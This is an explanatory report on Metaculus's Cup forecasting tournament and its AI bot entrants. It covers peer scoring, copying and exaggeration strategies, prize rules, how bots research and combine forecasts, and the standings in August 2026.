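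People can do all this too, if they have the time. With twenty questions open at once, spending fifteen minutes a day on each would take five hours. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week, and a program can work on many questions at the same time. Before bots were a serious concern, Metaculus wrote that people with good judgement may score badly because they lack time and forget to update their forecasts, which makes superior judgement harder to measure.

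Metaculus considered a leaderboard that would count only the last forecast before the Community Prediction appeared, and another that would count the forecast in place when a tenth of the question's time had passed. Both would have reduced the advantage of updating forecasts often. The Cup kept the average over time, so a bot's total depends on both the quality of its forecasts and how often it updates them. The totals alone don't show how much each contributed.

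A bot gets this advantage only if its maker programs it to update its forecasts. Metaculus' tournaments for bots do not require updating, and in spring 2026 their questions stayed open for only an hour and a half. A bot built for those tournaments could enter the Cup, forecast once on each question and then let its forecasts go out of date, as a busy person might.

### Copying the crowd

In the example with A, B and C, B scored +5.9 if the event happened and +14.4 if it didn't. B's 60% was the median of the three forecasts, so anyone who copied the median would have had a positive score either way. This is common, though it doesn't happen on every question. People with extreme forecasts lose many points when they are wrong, which lowers the average that Metaculus subtracts, and the median avoids most of those losses.

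A copier can therefore do well without knowing anything about the subject. At 14.8 points a question, a copier would score 740 points over fifty questions, more than any entrant had on 20 August. The comparison is rough, because the season wasn't over and the Cup's entrants aren't the same group as the forecasters on the whole site, but it suggests that copying could take someone close to the top.

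In 2022, Metaculus calculated that a simple bot that copied the median forecast on every question would have finished first in a Metaculus tournament on trade and won about 15% of the prize money. If the bot's owner had shared it with ten friends, their copies would almost certainly have taken most of the prize pool.

The company's answer was the delay before the Community Prediction appears. Using data from two tournaments, the company considered a bot that forecast 50% on yes-or-no questions while the median was hidden, then copied the median once it appeared. It estimated that the bot would have finished in the bottom half if the median was hidden for 20% to 30% of each question's duration.

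That estimate doesn't apply directly to the Cup. According to Metaculus, the crowd's forecast is usually hidden for two or three days, though it can stay hidden for weeks on some tournament questions. If it is hidden for five days, a copier who waits for it loses half the possible points on a question open for ten days, but only about 8% on one open for sixty.

The scoring has also changed since 2022, when Metaculus multiplied its measure of accuracy by coverage. It counted only coverage from the hidden period, so someone who only copied afterwards won no money. Today's total has no such multiplier, so a copier can skip the first few days, scoring 0 for them without having to guess 50%, and collect points for the rest of the question.

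But peer scores give some protection against copying, which the older rules didn't. If a fourth entrant joins A, B and C and copies B's 60%, B and the copier each get +3.9 if the event happens and +9.6 if it doesn't, two-thirds of what B scored without the copier. As more people copy, the average of the others' forecasts moves towards the median and the gain from copying shrinks towards zero. Ten friends with the same copying bot would mostly compete with one another. They also wouldn't distort the figure they were copying, since Metaculus leaves bots out of the Community Prediction by default.

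Moving towards the crowd can be good forecasting rather than cheating. If A sees that most people are well below 80%, they may know something that A doesn't, and A may be right to move to 70%. We can't tell from the total whether A did this or copied blindly. A score taken at the end of the hidden period would give a better indication, because nobody could yet have seen the crowd's forecast.

### Exaggerating to finish first

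A proper score encourages honesty in people who want as many points as possible on average, but someone who cares only about first place may do better by exaggerating. Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two forecasters and one event. One believes the chance is 80%, and the other says 90%. If the first forecaster is honest, she wins only when the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, her expected score is lower, but she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

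People do this in practice. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 college basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, the places that won prizes.

The Cup limits this mainly by having many questions. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that each of fifty unrelated events has an 80% chance of happening. If she forecasts 90% every time instead of 80%, she gains about 12 points on each event that happens and loses 69 on each one that doesn't. Exaggerating raises her total score only if at least 43 of the events happen, which has a 19% chance. On a single question, the same exaggeration would raise her score 80% of the time. This is why Metaculus calls its method "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough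 independent questions, though it doesn't say how many are enough.

A 19% chance may still appeal to someone who otherwise has no hope of first place. The chance can be higher if the questions are related, because a run of good or bad luck is more likely when the same event decides several of them. The prizes also encourage some risk. An entrant's share of the money depends on the square of their total, so a very good season earns disproportionately more than an average one.

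The temptation to exaggerate a forecast is strongest near the end of a tournament. Suppose one yes-or-no question is left, the leader is 40 points ahead and has forecast 60%, and the entrant in second place also believes 60%. If she forecasts 60%, they get the same score on the question and she finishes second. In a large field, forecasting 90% from the start would put her first if the event happened, which she thinks has a 60% chance. But her expected score would be 31 points lower, and if the event didn't happen, she would fall another 139 points behind and might lose second place. She would also have to guess the leader's forecast and hope the leader didn't change it.

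No adjustment to the points can remove the problem entirely. Witkowski and colleagues prove that if a contest picks its winner by a fixed rule from the forecasts and outcomes, honesty can't always be strictly the best way to win. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, but forecasters can report infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest forecasts must do as well as honest ones. They propose a lottery in which a better relative score gives a forecaster a better chance of the prize. Any exaggeration then reduces the chance of winning, but the most accurate forecaster can still lose the draw.

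## How bots were admitted, and how ranking and prizes worked

People and bots earn points in the Cup the same way, but only people can win prize money. In a notice to bot makers before the summer 2026 season, Metaculus said bots could not win prizes in the Cup but recommended it for comparing a bot with human forecasters on a wide range of questions.

In July 2024, Metaculus described the old Quarterly Cup as "humans-only", but by early 2025 two of Metaculus's own bots were competing in it.

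### Entering a bot

A bot's maker first signs up as an ordinary user. According to Metaculus's 2026 instructions, the maker then creates a bot on the settings page and copies an access token, which works like a password for a program. The bot submits its forecasts through the site's API (application programming interface), which lets programs read questions and enter forecasts without using the web pages. It sends the token with its forecasts to identify its account.

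Metaculus also supplies a template and a 30-minute walkthrough. In 2024, the basic template fetched recent news through Perplexity, a search service, and asked an OpenAI model for a forecast. Bot makers can test their programs in a practice area with one question of each type. Entering a bot in the Cup therefore takes very little programming. A bot in the table may be anything from an unchanged template to a company's main product.

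A bot built for Metaculus' other tournaments may need changes, because in the Cup a forecast earns points for as long as it stands. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it, though users can change this setting. If the default also applies to forecasts sent through the API, a bot that forecasts once on a sixty-day question would earn points for only six days. A maker who knows this can easily program the bot to renew its forecasts on a timer.

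Some of the general competition rules fit bots poorly. Metaculus bars its employees from every contest, yet it enters its own bots in the Cup. Several people may not compete through one account unless the contest allows it, but a team usually builds a company's bot. The rules also forbid anyone from entering a contest twice. Metaculus presumably doesn't mean this to stop someone from having both a personal account and a bot, since users create bots from their own settings page. In practice, its invitation to bot makers seems to override these rules.

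### People who use AI, and bots that get human help

Under the same rules, people may use AI as long as "the final submissions reflect their own decisions and understanding". If a model gives an event an 18% chance, a forecaster may enter 18% after reading the model's argument and finding it convincing, but may not paste in the number without reading the question. Metaculus can't tell from the forecasts alone whether someone followed this rule.

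The prize gives people a reason to break this rule, because a forecast that earns nothing from a bot account can earn money from a human one. Metaculus can disqualify anyone it catches, but it counts undetected bot forecasts as human in both the table and the Community Prediction. The number of people who break the rule is unknown.

A person can also help a bot. Metaculus forbids this in its $50,000 tournament for bots, but neither its general rules nor its summer 2026 notice extends the ban to the Cup. A maker who saw that a bot had misread the question about the Pope's travel could apparently correct the program and have it forecast again. Part of the bot's score would then come from human judgement, and the leaderboard wouldn't show how much, though the maker might consider the fix ordinary debugging and no prize money would be at stake.

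### The separate tournament for bots

The $50,000 tournament is part of FutureEval, Metaculus' programme for measuring AI forecasting, which offers bot makers about $175,000 a year in prizes. Its summer 2026 season opened on 18 May with 300 to 500 questions planned, and Wilson counts 274 bots in it. A maker could join at any time and would start with 0 points, in the middle of the leaderboard. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated credits for running their models. Metaculus expected to ask makers to use fewer OpenAI credits, which had been running out fastest.

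| | Metaculus Cup | $50,000 bot tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | People and bots | Bots |
| Questions per season | About 50 | 300–500 |
| Who can win money | People | Bot makers |
| Updating forecasts | Affects the score | Not required |
| Human help for bots | No published ban | Banned |
| Comment with each forecast | Not required | Required |

Under the basic rules in Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026), a bot must forecast with no "human in the loop" and post a comment explaining its reasoning with each forecast. Each user can have only one prize-eligible bot. Makers must also be willing to share their code or a description of how the bot works, and to let someone from Metaculus inspect the code.

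Under Metaculus's 2024 rules, the ban on human involvement means that a maker's opinion on a question must not influence the bot's forecast in any way. Makers also may not change their bot's program in response to its forecast on an open question. For example, a maker might see the bot give 97% on the Pope's travel, decide that it was wrong to count visits to Italy, and rewrite the instructions to exclude them. The new forecast would then be partly the maker's own. The same change is allowed after the question closes, because it can then affect only later questions.

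However, a bot may use human opinions. The 2024 rules let it consult anything human forecasters can generally see, including public forecasts on Metaculus and other sites. A bot that averages the prices on several prediction markets has no human in the loop in Metaculus' sense, which concerns only the owner's involvement, even though other people may have supplied nearly all of its judgement.

Metaculus asks for comments because it doesn't want to force makers to publish their prompts and designs. In 2024 a forecast counted only if the bot had posted an explanation, which stayed hidden from competitors until the question closed. Makers who want prize money must also fill in a survey about their bots, which Metaculus uses to study which designs work. Those who took part in both the fall 2025 and spring 2026 tournaments had to complete both surveys to be eligible for a spring prize.

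Metaculus's general rules make bots ineligible for prizes unless a contest's own rules allow them, and the Cup has kept that default. The $7,500 Market Pulse tournament does pay bots and, unlike the Cup, requires them to keep updating their forecasts.

### Whether a bot takes a numbered place

Metaculus describes bots as having ranks. In an account of the first Quarterly Cup of 2025, it wrote that its bots "were ranked 277th and 299th" at one point. It had also asked forecasters whether one of them would finish in the top 100, and resolved the question as Yes. De Neufville likewise says that Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup, and his table from 20 August lists people and bots together in order of points.

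Metaculus' documentation has no rule on whether a bot takes up a rank that would otherwise go to a person. On 20 August, the top human, benshindel, had the second-highest total, behind a bot called laertes. Metaculus could rank benshindel second, or first with a bot listed above. *AI forecasting in 2026* puts a bot "23rd of 539 humans" in the fall 2025 Cup, which could mean that the bot was 23rd in the whole table or that its score would have placed it 23rd in a table of people.

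Whether bots take up ranks could affect who gets a medal. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, the top 1% of a tournament's entrants receive gold, the next 1% silver and the next 3% bronze. The medal rules don't mention bots either. In a season with 1,130 entrants, as in spring 2026, the top 1% is about eleven entrants. With five bots in the top ten and a person in eleventh, six people would get gold if bots take up ranks and eleven if they don't.

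### Whether bots affect other people's scores

A peer score compares a forecast with all the other forecasts on the question. Metaculus doesn't specify in its documentation whether these include forecasts from bots. It excludes bots from the Community Prediction, but their forecasts could still affect other entrants' peer scores, because Metaculus calculates those from the individual forecasts.

In a small field this would make a large difference. In the earlier example, A, B and C gave 80%, 60% and 40% to an event that happened, and A scored +49.0. If a bot joined with a forecast of 90%, A's score would fall to +28.8 if Metaculus included the bot in the average, and stay at +49.0 if it didn't.

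The effect is much smaller in a field the size of the Cup's. Suppose 95 people and five bots answer every question, and the bots average 15 points a question more than the people. Including the bots would lower everyone's score by about 0.8 points a question, or about 38 points over a season of fifty questions. The order would hardly change among people who answered every question, because they would all lose nearly the same amount. But someone who answered only half the questions would lose about 19 points, and could overtake someone who had answered them all.

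Whichever method Metaculus uses, the difference is too small to explain why bots were near the top in August. But 38 points might decide whether a person with a low positive total wins a prize.

### Whether bots count in the Community Prediction

Metaculus leaves bots out of its combined forecasts by default and labels the exceptions "Include Bots". Metaculus' *What will be the score ratio of the highest performing bot* (2025), a practice question about the summer 2025 Cup, has this label. No general rule includes bots on Cup questions, so the Community Prediction on a Cup question should be a median of human forecasts unless the label appears.

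It makes sense to keep bots and people apart because bots could easily outnumber people. A Cup question may draw about a hundred human forecasters. If all 274 bots from the summer tournament answered it too, the median would mostly reflect the bots' forecasts, and many of those bots might be running the same few language models.

The Community Prediction excludes bot accounts, but AI can still influence it indirectly. If a person asks a language model for help and enters a forecast close to its answer, that forecast counts like any other.

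### How the $5,000 was split between forecasts and comments

When Metaculus launched the Cup in 2025, it split the $5,000 between a prize for forecasting and a prize for the ten best comments on Cup questions. One person could win for several comments, up to a total of $750. That limit would matter only if the comment prize was more than $750, so forecasting probably got less than $4,250.

A comment could win a prize even if it argued for the wrong outcome, as long as its reasoning was good. Under peer scoring, an entrant who shares a useful fact helps the others improve their forecasts, which lowers the entrant's own score. The comment prize makes up for this by paying people to share what they know.

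The 2026 prize split is unconfirmed. Metaculus advertises "$5,000 in prizes on the line" for the fall season and doesn't mention comments in its description. It may have dropped the comment prize or just left it out of a short summary. Any estimate of a forecaster's summer 2026 winnings is therefore uncertain, even with everyone's final points.

### Points and squared points

Under Metaculus' standard rules, entrants are ranked by their total points, but their shares of the prize money are proportional to the square of that total. Anyone with a negative total gets nothing. In *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, the company's announcement of the rule, Sylvain gives an example with a $1,000 prize and 30 questions. The table adds what three of the five forecasters would get if shares were proportional to points; the other two have negative totals and win nothing.

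| Forecaster | Total points | Prize by points | Prize by squared points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores +40 on every question | 1,200 | $571 | $762 |
| Equally good, but joins halfway | 600 | $286 | $190 |
| Scores +10 on every question | 300 | $143 | $48 |

The late entrant has half the winner's points but gets only a quarter as much money. Metaculus wanted this because it rewards people for answering every question and starting early. Under the system Metaculus replaced in 2024, someone who joined halfway still got about 39% of what they would have won if they had started on time.

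For tournaments that end after 1 June 2025, Metaculus pays no prize below $50, to save administrative costs, and gives the money to entrants with higher scores. In this example, the forecaster with 300 points would now get nothing, and the other two would share the extra $48 and finish with $800 and $200. In the Cup, the minimum means that at most 100 people can win a forecasting prize, and the real number must be lower because the shares are unequal.

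Squaring the points makes less difference between two entrants with similar totals. On 20 August, benshindel had 620.6 points and Hippopotamus_bartholomeus, the next human, had 587.6. If the season had ended that day, benshindel's prize would have been 1.12 times as large as Hippopotamus_bartholomeus's, compared with 1.06 times if prizes were proportional to unsquared points.

Metaculus also considered a steeper formula, an exponential. According to its *New Tournament Scoring*, the company wanted the best forecasters to get a bigger share of the prizes, and it compared squares with exponentials. An exponential turns a fixed lead in points into a fixed ratio of prizes, so as the number of questions grows and leads widen, one person ends up with nearly everything. If the prizes of the two leading humans were proportional to the exponential of their points divided by 100, their gap of 33 points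 would make one prize 1.39 times the other. In a season ten times as long, with everyone scoring at the same rate, the gap would be 330 points and the ratio 27. Squaring would keep the ratio at 1.12 in both seasons.

Sylvain writes that in some past tournaments a single user had won more than 90% of the money, which discouraged people who fell behind early. When Metaculus applied the new prize rule to old results, the winner's average prize was smaller and the top ten together received more.

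### What happens to a bot's share

Judging by the table of a 2024 bot tournament, Metaculus seems to leave out the points of bots that can't win money when it divides the prize pool, so these bots wouldn't reduce other people's prizes. The winner had 3,833.4 points and a "take" of 14.69 million, which is the square of that score. The entrant in fourth place had 3,355.2 points but has a dash instead of a take or a prize. The table doesn't include a reason for the dash, but the entrant may have been one of Metaculus' own bots.

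Without the ineligible entrants, the takes add up to about 98.5 million. The winner's take of 14.69 million is 14.9% of that, and 14.9% of the $30,000 pool is about the $4,477 shown in the table. If Metaculus had counted everyone with a positive total, the winner would have received only about $3,900. So Metaculus seems to remove ineligible entrants before calculating the shares but keep them in the ranking. If it does the same in the Cup, bots can lower people's ranks without reducing their prize money.

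Without the ban, bots would have won a good part of the prize pool. The leading bot had 660.6 points on 20 August, which would have earned it a prize 13% larger than benshindel's.

The ban also changes bot makers' incentives. A person in tenth place has a reason to protect a good total, because each point adds a little to the prize. A company that enters a bot for publicity may care only about finishing first. Exaggerated forecasts can improve its chance of that, even though they lower its expected score, and it has no prize money to lose if they fail. But a company that wants an honest test of its product has good reason not to exaggerate, and so does one that sells forecasts to customers who will notice overconfidence.

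### The community against Dylan Matthews

The Community Prediction excluded bots, so the summer's side contest against Dylan Matthews mainly compared a crowd of people with one person. The result of the contest is unconfirmed.

Forecasters had reason to think a guest could win. One consideration under Metaculus' question on the contest was that "Nathan won in the Spring Cup", apparently a reference to the previous season's guest. Another was that Matthews' recalculated average peer score should put him within range of the Community Prediction. If the crowd did as well in the Cup as it does across the site, Matthews would have needed one of the summer's best totals to beat it.

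A bot has one advantage over the crowd, because it can copy the Community Prediction once it appears. Its result against the crowd therefore depends mostly on the first few days of each question and on the questions where its forecast differs from the crowd's. A bot that often misses those first days will probably lose, since the crowd starts earning points as soon as a few people have forecast.

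It is also unconfirmed whether the summer contest affected the prize money. In fall 2026, Metaculus will add $2,500 to the $5,000 pool if the Community Prediction beats that season's guest, Kiko Llaneras. If the extra money is split in the usual proportions, a forecaster who would have won $200 will get $300. A single forecast barely moves the community median, so the bonus gives entrants little reason to forecast differently. It gives them somewhat more reason to post useful facts in the comments, which can change many people's forecasts.

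## How the competing bots made their forecasts

Most forecasting bots run on language models that anyone can pay to use, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude. The bots' makers add a scaffold, a program that directs the model's searches, prompts and calculations. A simple scaffold gives the model the question and some recent news, then passes on its answer. A more elaborate one starts several copies of the model, has them research different parts of the question and compares their results.

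This example shows how a bot might forecast the question of whether the Pope would visit a country other than Spain before September. The probabilities are invented.

### Reading the question and searching for evidence

Some of the simplest bots in the Cup are the Metac bots, which Metaculus runs itself and describes in its *FutureEval Spring Results*. Each one searches the internet, fills in a prompt of about 30 lines, gets five forecasts from its model and submits a combination of them. The prompt includes the question's title and background, the rules for resolving it, a summary of the news and today's date. The model needs the rules because the answer may depend on details such as whether a day trip to Italy counts. It needs the date because its knowledge stops at the end of its training.

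The prompt also states that the conditions for a Yes "have not yet been satisfied", which helps stop bots from mistaking an open question for a resolved one and submitting a near-certain forecast. Bot makers often see this bug, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. But a Cup question can stay open for days after the event has happened, so if Metaculus uses the same prompt in the Cup, the statement will sometimes be false.

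A simple bot searches once. In an agentic search, the model reads the first results and decides what to look for next. It might find a report that the Pope is going to France, then search the Vatican's announcements for the dates. The AIA Forecaster, described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), searches news sources this way. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in a live test, its Brier score (where lower is better) was 3.6 times as high without search as with it.

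Which search company a bot uses seems to matter much less. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups. The best setup averaged 3.47 points per question and the second best averaged 3.23, but the uncertainty on each was several points.

Some useful evidence never appears in English news reports. De Neufville writes that for one Cup question, Preseen's bot interpreted Amharic election results from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board. For the papal question, the bot followed Vatican newsletters. A person could do both, using a translation tool for the Amharic, but would have to think of it and find the time.

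A bot can read many sources for a single forecast. Astral Codex Ten used a program from a company called FutureSearch to forecast whether colds would halve by 2040. After two minutes, the program had read 16 websites and started three subagents, which are separate copies of a model working on parts of the task. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources, at a cost of $8.

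### Reasoning to a probability

Forecasters often start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. For the papal question, a bot could count how many summers in recent decades included a papal trip abroad, then adjust for trips already announced. De Neufville argues that people often rely on judgement because the analysis would take them too long. A bot can do that analysis, and he thinks it can base almost every part of a forecast on explicit base rates.

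With the Metac prompt, the model writes four things before its final number: how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one way the answer could be No, and one way it could be Yes. The prompt then includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible advice for Metaculus questions, since 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring 2026 bot tournament resolved No.

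Breaking an event into steps can also help. FutureSearch's forecast on colds depended on several things all going right, including the biology, the timetable and whether people would use the treatments. If an outcome needs four steps and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, its probability is about 6%. But if success at one step makes the others more likely, a model that treats the steps as independent and multiplies their chances will get a number that is too low.

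Giving a model more time to reason seems to improve its forecasts. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots, with one bot in each pair on a standard setting and the other on a setting with more reasoning. The bot with more reasoning scored higher in all eight pairs. With GPT-5.1, the average score rose from 4.56 points a question on the standard setting to 11.3 with more reasoning. If the setting made no difference and the pairs were independent, the chance of this happening in all eight would be 1 in 256. The pairs were not fully independent, however, because they answered the same questions.

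### Combining several forecasts

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose five runs on the papal question give 4%, 6%, 7%, 10% and 95%, with the last one high because it counted a visit to Italy. Taking the median, 7%, protects the bot from a single misreading. But if the rules do count Italy, only the 95% run was based on the correct reading, and an entrant that held at 7% would finish about 263 points behind one that held at 97%.

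The AIA Forecaster handles such disagreements with a supervisor, another copy of the model that compares the forecasts and reconciles them. For example, it could notice that the runs disagree about Italy and check the rules again. Better research also reduces disagreement between runs. In one experiment summarised in *AI forecasting in 2026*, searching repeatedly instead of once reduced the share of cases with large disagreements from 21% to 6%.

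Running the same model five times can't remove an error that the model makes every time. The benefit of averaging depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. If each forecast has errors of the same typical size σ, and the correlation between any two is ρ, the error of an average of n forecasts has a typical size of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging five forecasts reduces the typical error by only 8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, but by 28% if the correlation is 0.4. This is why some bot makers combine models from different companies. Jan Flatley-Feldman's nostreambot, which came 11th in the spring bot tournament, includes xAI's Grok because Grok's errors are less like those of the other models.

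The additional forecasts also have to be good. Metaculus tested this by combining the bots from the spring tournament into teams and comparing each team with the site's Pro Forecasters. The head-to-head score it used compares two sides at one moment and is 0 when they do equally well. The best bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. In summer, Wilson reports, the top ten bots scored −0.26 as a team, and all 274 together scored −12.08. A median limits the effect of a few bad forecasts, but not when weak bots make up most of the team.

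A bot doesn't always need a large pipeline to forecast well. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe two systems that tied for second place on ForecastBench. Cassi built one, which had many stages. xAI built the other by giving an early version of Grok 4.20 the question and its usual search and programming tools, then averaging eight forecasts. The two systems used different models, so the tie doesn't show that Cassi's extra stages were useless.

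### Correcting the model's confidence

If a bot's 95% forecasts come true only 85% of the time, its maker can correct them with a formula. The usual one is Platt scaling, which first converts a probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and then calculates

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The maker chooses a and b to fit questions whose answers are already known. An a below 1 moves forecasts towards 50%, and an a above 1 moves them away from it. With b at 0, an a of 0.8 changes 95% to 91%, while an a of 1.3 changes 80% to 86%. The correction helps only if the bot keeps making the same kind of mistake, so a new model may need new values.

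*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that when Metaculus applied the method to bot forecasts from the first half of 2025, the Brier score on yes-or-no questions improved slightly, by 0.016. Cassi told Bastani and colleagues that it makes no such correction because current models are already broadly well calibrated.

A cruder method is to cap forecasts, for example by never going below 3% or above 97%. Under the Cup's scoring, a bot that forecasts 97% instead of 99.9% scores about 3 points less if it is right and 340 points more if it is wrong, assuming the forecast stands for the whole time the question is open. The cap helps if the bot's 99.9% forecasts are wrong more than about once in 116 times. A bot maker worried about bugs or misread rules could easily expect a higher failure rate than that.

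### Submitting and updating

A bot's program has to put each forecast into a form that Metaculus accepts before submitting it. The site rejects numeric forecasts that place almost all their probability outside the permitted range. Metaculus notes that this prevents bots from being scored on their worst mistakes, though the website also stops people from entering such forecasts.

Ordinary programming errors can lose a bot many points. Nostreambot once lost 80 points on one question because of a mistake with units, and it lost about 150 more by missing ten questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* therefore advises makers to get a bot running reliably before they add anything complicated.

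In the Cup, a bot also has to keep its forecast up to date to earn full points. It can repeat the whole process on a timer, or watch for news and repeat it only when something changes. On the papal question, the announcement of the French trip's dates should have triggered an update.

Frequent updates cost money. The 15 highest-scoring prize winners who answered Metaculus's survey on the fall 2025 bot tournament spent about $1.40 a question. At that price, updating forecasts daily on fifty questions, each open for a month, would cost $2,100. That is a lot for a hobbyist who can't win a prize in the Cup, but little for a company that wants publicity. A cheap check for relevant news before each update would reduce the cost but might miss something.

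### Where bots still go wrong

Bots can't always read web pages that people can read. De Neufville says that JavaScript, the code many sites use to load their content, is a particular problem, but he expects it to be fairly easy to fix. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot tournament, already has a workaround. Its maker says the bot takes screenshots of the pages that will decide a question and has GPT-5 read them, or uses a tool called BrowserUse.

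De Neufville considers other flaws harder to fix. Bots sometimes apply probability incorrectly, are too confident in their own reasoning or miss connections that another forecaster would make. On the Ethiopian question, for example, a bot might find the report that 46 constituencies would not vote and still fail to adjust its estimate of the ruling party's possible share of parliament. Calibration can't fix a mistake like that, because the bot may be no more confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

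He also thinks models lack the sense of how things usually go that people get from experience, but he now believes this matters less than he once thought. He points out that people make all these mistakes too. His work with Preseen gives him a close view of one bot and a commercial interest in its reputation.

### What is known about each entrant

**Preseen.** Venia Veselovsky and Theo Summer founded the company. *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, by Agarwal (2026), an investor in the company, gives the fullest description of its method. He writes that the system produces a forecast in fifteen minutes and keeps updating it afterwards. Separate agents work from primary records, and the system reconciles their estimates as one would reconcile those of a panel of analysts.

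Veselovsky spent months collecting data for the agents, including satellite images, government purchasing records, diplomatic flight movements and international school enrolments. Agarwal says the system detected unusual Russian flights last December before anyone had reported them, but he doesn't say what they turned out to mean. Without a count of false alarms, this one case is weak evidence that such data improve the forecasts.

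Summer had built an earlier forecasting tool on GPT-4 and abandoned it because it made too many mathematical errors. It is unknown which language models Preseen uses now. The company has at least two bots, Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut, but how they differ is also unknown. Agarwal describes every resolved question as a training example, which could mean that Preseen trains its own model or only adjusts the scaffold.

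**Mantic**, the company that runs manticAI, has published experiments with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and modify. Mantic trained the model further on forecasting questions, which raised its score on old Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025 from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The best combination Mantic found was this model with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

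However, *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that Mantic had not used that combination in live forecasting when the synthesis came out in May. Tests on old questions can also overstate a model's accuracy if its training data or search results include information about the outcomes. The models behind manticAI in the summer Cup are unknown.

Bright Line Watch has published forecasts from Mantic and Preseen with the reasoning their systems supplied. Readers can check the facts and the argument behind a forecast, but they can't tell from the reasoning which models produced it or how many other forecasts the system combined with it.

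**Cassi** described its ForecastBench entry to Bastani and colleagues. The system divides a question into smaller ones, searches with a service called Tavily and filters the results for relevance and date. In that version, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 made forecasts, and another model used their reasoning to produce the final forecast. A July 2026 update, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, gives the same outline without naming the models.

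When a question came from a prediction platform, Cassi's system also compared its forecast with the market price. If the two were far apart, a model could review the forecast and change it. The system's Brier score was nearly 0.01 better with this comparison than without it. It is unknown whether Cassi's Cup bot makes the same check against the Community Prediction. If it does, some of its accuracy comes from human forecasters.

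**laertes.** This bot's operator, models and method are unknown. The leaderboard that de Neufville reproduces labels it as a bot, and Astral Codex Ten counts it among the AIs in the top ten in both spring and summer, but neither identifies its operator. No bot called laertes finished in the top ten of the spring bot tournament, though its maker could have competed there under another name. Its lead in the summer Cup in August may have come from excellent research, or from frequent updates, the crowd's forecasts or help from its maker.

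Metaculus built the **Metac bots**, and their code and prompts are public. Each bot is named after its model and search service. In both 2025 Cups for which results are available, the best-known entry was metac-gemini-2-5-pro+asknews, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the news service AskNews. In spring 2026, it was a bot that used Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It is not known which Metac bots entered the summer Cup.

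Metaculus gives its bots nearly the same prompt every season, which makes them useful for comparing models and as a baseline for other bot makers. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that the five best scaffolded bots in the fall 2025 bot tournament scored 5 to 11 points more per question than a bot without their scaffolding. Models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold was equivalent to roughly six months to a year of model improvement. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because luck helps bots reach the top five. In November 2026, Alexander estimated that general models were about six months behind the specialised systems.

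### What the surveys of bot makers found

Metaculus's surveys of bot makers can show only which choices correlated with better scores. The answers and scores come from the bot tournament, not the Cup. Bots don't have to update their forecasts in that tournament, so the surveys provide little evidence about what makes a bot good at updating.

Metaculus received 39 answers for fall 2025, 29 of them from prize winners. It concluded that scaffolding matters much more once everyone uses a leading model, as 34 of the 39 already did. The winners typically called a language model about 28 times per question, and the others seven times.

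For spring 2026, Metaculus received 58 answers and used up to 42 in its correlations, leaving out bots that had forecast on fewer than 100 questions. A correlation of +1 would mean that a feature and the score rise together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated. Several of the fall results largely disappeared:

| Feature of the bot | Correlation with score, fall 2025 | Correlation with score, spring 2026 |
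|---|---|---|
| More research sources | +0.42 (39 makers) | +0.19 (42 makers) |
| Caps its forecasts | +0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 (41 makers) |
| Calculates base rates rigorously | +0.38 (prize winners only) | +0.02 (41 makers) |
| More hours of development | +0.08 (all respondents) | +0.32 (41 makers) |

The surveys are not exact repeats of each other, since two of the fall figures cover only winners and the spring analysis used average scores instead of totals. The fall numbers were also fragile because they depended on few bots. Among the 29 winners, six of the top 15 (40%) calculated base rates rigorously, compared with one of the other 14 (7%).

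In spring, the strongest correlation was with using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast (+0.42 among 40 makers). On its own, a correlation that strong would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But Metaculus tested 33 features, and with that many, one or two will usually look convincing by chance. After Metaculus corrected for this, none of the features was statistically significant. Makers who switched to the newest model may also have been the ones who maintained their bots most carefully.

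Even so, Metaculus reports that the ten highest-placed bot makers who answered the spring survey all used GPT-5.2 or later for at least part of their final forecast. Prize winners have to answer the survey, so the ten probably included Preseen, Mantic and Cassi, which all had bots near the top.

Looking up similar questions was associated with better results in both seasons. In fall, 34% of winners looked for similar questions that had already resolved, and none of the ten other makers did. In spring, checking similar Metaculus questions or prediction markets correlated with score (+0.34) among 41 makers. A similar question can supply a base rate, but a current market can also supply other people's forecast of the same event, so part of this advantage may come from using their forecasts.

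The bot makers' own advice is even less reliable. Thirty-seven of them told Metaculus what others should learn from their experience, but few had the means to test two versions of a bot against each other. Metaculus expects some of their shared beliefs to be mistaken.

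## How the bots placed, from 2025 to summer 2026

On 20 August 2026, a bot called laertes led the summer Cup by 40 points. The final order is unconfirmed, so the best guide to how the bots did is the table de Neufville published two days later, before the season ended.

| Place on 20 August (unfinished) | Entrant | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes (bot) | 660.6 |
| 2 | benshindel | 620.6 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | 587.6 |
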